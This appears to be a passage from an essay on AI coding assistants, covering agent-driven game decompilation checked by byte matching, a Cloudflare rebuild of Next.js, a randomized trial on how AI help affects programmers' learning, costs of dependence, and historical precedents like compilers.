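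An agent can repeat this loop unattended for hours. If each attempt at a function has a 5 per cent chance of matching, a match takes 20 attempts on average, and 100 independent attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one. A person who needed ten minutes to judge each attempt would spend more than three hours on an average function. The automatic comparison removes almost all of that time, so a model that fails 19 times out of 20 can still be well worth using.

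Lewis, in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would decompile about 79 per cent of the functions in *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game. Lewis later reached 100 per cent with the help of newer agents. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of work on a shooter, with help from the community. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83 per cent of its functions now match the original byte for byte. At the $5 per million tokens used in an earlier example, 500 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million. Subscriptions and discounts for text that a model has already read can make the real bill far smaller, but the computing still costs money even when the results are easy to check.

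AI does not deserve all the credit. According to TechSpot, many of the projects in the headlines rest on five or six years of volunteer work, and good tools for taking programs apart and comparing them already existed.

The check also doesn't measure readability. Code can match byte for byte and still have meaningless names and a convoluted structure. Willison quotes Lewis's view that identical bytes are not enough, and that the source code should also look like something a programmer of the time might have written. A person has to judge that by reading the code, and modders who want to change the game depend on its being readable.

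Decompilation projects also show what happens when code cannot be checked against the original bytes. People often want a port, a version that runs on a different machine, and a port cannot match those bytes. Lewis still had bugs to remove from the new version of *Snowboard Kids 2* after the decompilation was complete. On 15 October 2026 the website decomp.dev, which tracked the progress of such projects, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its administrator, known as Encounter, who agreed that AI could greatly speed up decompilation "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". But opportunists were taking volunteers' unfinished work and racing to release barely functional ports. Others were wasting tokens just to raise the percentage of matched functions, which had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers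 game". The volunteers lost a shared hobby, which no calculation of hours saved would include.

Most projects with tests can check some of a program's behavior but not all of it. Bennett describes an attempt by the internet company Cloudflare to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, with AI agents. Some agents reviewed the code and others responded to their comments. Next.js has a large set of tests, so the agents seemed to have a thorough way to check their work. The team decided which features to include and then copied the tests for those features. It left out a test of what happens when a file that controls access lacks a required part. The first public release could not run even the standard starter application, and outsiders found security flaws in the release. Mature projects add many such tests after accidents, but these tests protect a rebuilt program only if somebody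 copies them.

Few programmers start with a finished program they want to reproduce exactly. The closest common case is replacing old business software. A bank can run last year's transactions through both versions and compare every balance, which is a much better check than reading the new code. But matching the old balances also reproduces any errors in them, unless someone decides which differences are improvements.

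### When an optional tool becomes a necessary one

A tool that nobody needs at first can become necessary if people stop learning to work without it. In *Use of IA for PR*, a message to a mailing list for the D programming language, Piolat (2026) says he uses Cursor only every other month, "just in case". He had heard that working without such tools can start to feel "as if you forgot how to walk".

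*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help prevents people from learning in the first place. The study recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that counts the seconds while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the ideas behind Trio.

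The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent, although 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, reports averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such trials. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors, with a median of three each against one, and had to fix them.

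AI saved about two minutes on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is less certain than the quiz scores. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the recorded times probably understate the difference. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. The people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python, so Shen and Tamkin added hints for the main trial. In two earlier pilots, at least a quarter of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

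Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
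| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The trial assigned the assistant at random, but people chose how to use it, so the table is a weak basis for advice. Those who asked about concepts may simply have been more interested or more able. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise notes that the trial establishes the average effect but only describes the differences between patterns of use. Each row also covers only two to seven people, so the scores could look quite different in another trial.

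The average effect varies across other experiments. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that AI added roughly a quarter to what students learned in one session, as measured by a test without it, and that a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later work without it. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed on logic puzzles while they had AI was a poor guide to what they could do alone. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not.

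These findings are reasonably consistent if AI helps people who use it to understand something and harms those who use it to avoid understanding. For programming, Shen and Tamkin's trial is the more direct evidence, but it covers one library, one hour and a chat assistant from 2024. They expect people to do even less with coding agents, and so to learn less. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it, nor did it follow anyone long enough to show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

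The compiler provides a longer test. In 1953 almost every programmer could read and write machine or assembly language. Few need to today, though figures on how far the skill has declined are hard to find. According to Lewis, decompilation projects used to be limited mainly by the time of a handful of experts, which hints that the skill had become rare. It has not vanished, however. In *Show HN*, jackpriceburns describes joining a decompilation project with almost no experience of C or assembly, finding few good resources for learning, and building an online course within months. Most programmers may individually depend on compilers, but enough people understand assembly to repair the compilers.

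Losing this skill has done most programmers little harm, because they seldom need it to use a compiler safely. The compiler's maintainers find most of its errors. A programmer who works with a model needs to read code and find errors to check the model's work, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested these skills. If they fade, T0 rises because work by hand takes longer, and defects are more likely to get through. The harm would be smaller if models became so reliable, or other checks so good, that people seldom had to read code.

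Dependence also affects what people pay. In the running example, a job takes 5 hours by hand and 2.5 with the tool. At 100 an hour, leaving defects aside, the programmer would pay up to 250 to use the tool on that job. If the same job later takes that programmer 8 hours by hand, the limit rises to 550, and the vendor can charge more for a tool that has not improved. Users of today's most widely used compilers don't face this risk, because those compilers are free and anyone may keep a copy of the current version. Models cost money whenever they run. Willison (2026) reports that Simon Couch, a heavy user of Claude Code, estimated his own use at $15 to $20 a day, or $315 to $420 over 21 working days. Castor expects subscriptions to become more expensive. Competition works against this, and Lewis found that GLM, a cheaper rival to the leading models, was probably the best value for decompilation.

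### How far the precedents go

Programmers once managed without compilers and still benefited from them, so having managed without AI does not show that they don't need it. A tool can also be worth having despite its errors. The first FORTRAN compiler was full of errors when it reached its users, and it was still useful to them.

Bad tools can have the same history as good ones, so continuity alone doesn't show that a tool is worth using. A code generator could take six hours, including checking, to do a job that takes five by hand. It could still automate lower-level work that nobody needs it to do, and conservative programmers could dislike it, as some once disliked compilers and IDEs. Everything Haldar lists in favour of continuity would be true of this generator, but it would waste an hour on every job.

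Haldar's series of steps also has a selection effect, because it includes only tools that lasted. In 1986 Brooks reviewed nine developments that people hoped would transform programming. One, object-oriented programming, became a standard way to organise code. Another was graphical programming, in which people would draw programs as diagrams. Its supporters could also have cited the compiler as a precedent, but most programmers still write text. Nobody in 1986 could have predicted from FORTRAN's success which of the nine would last.
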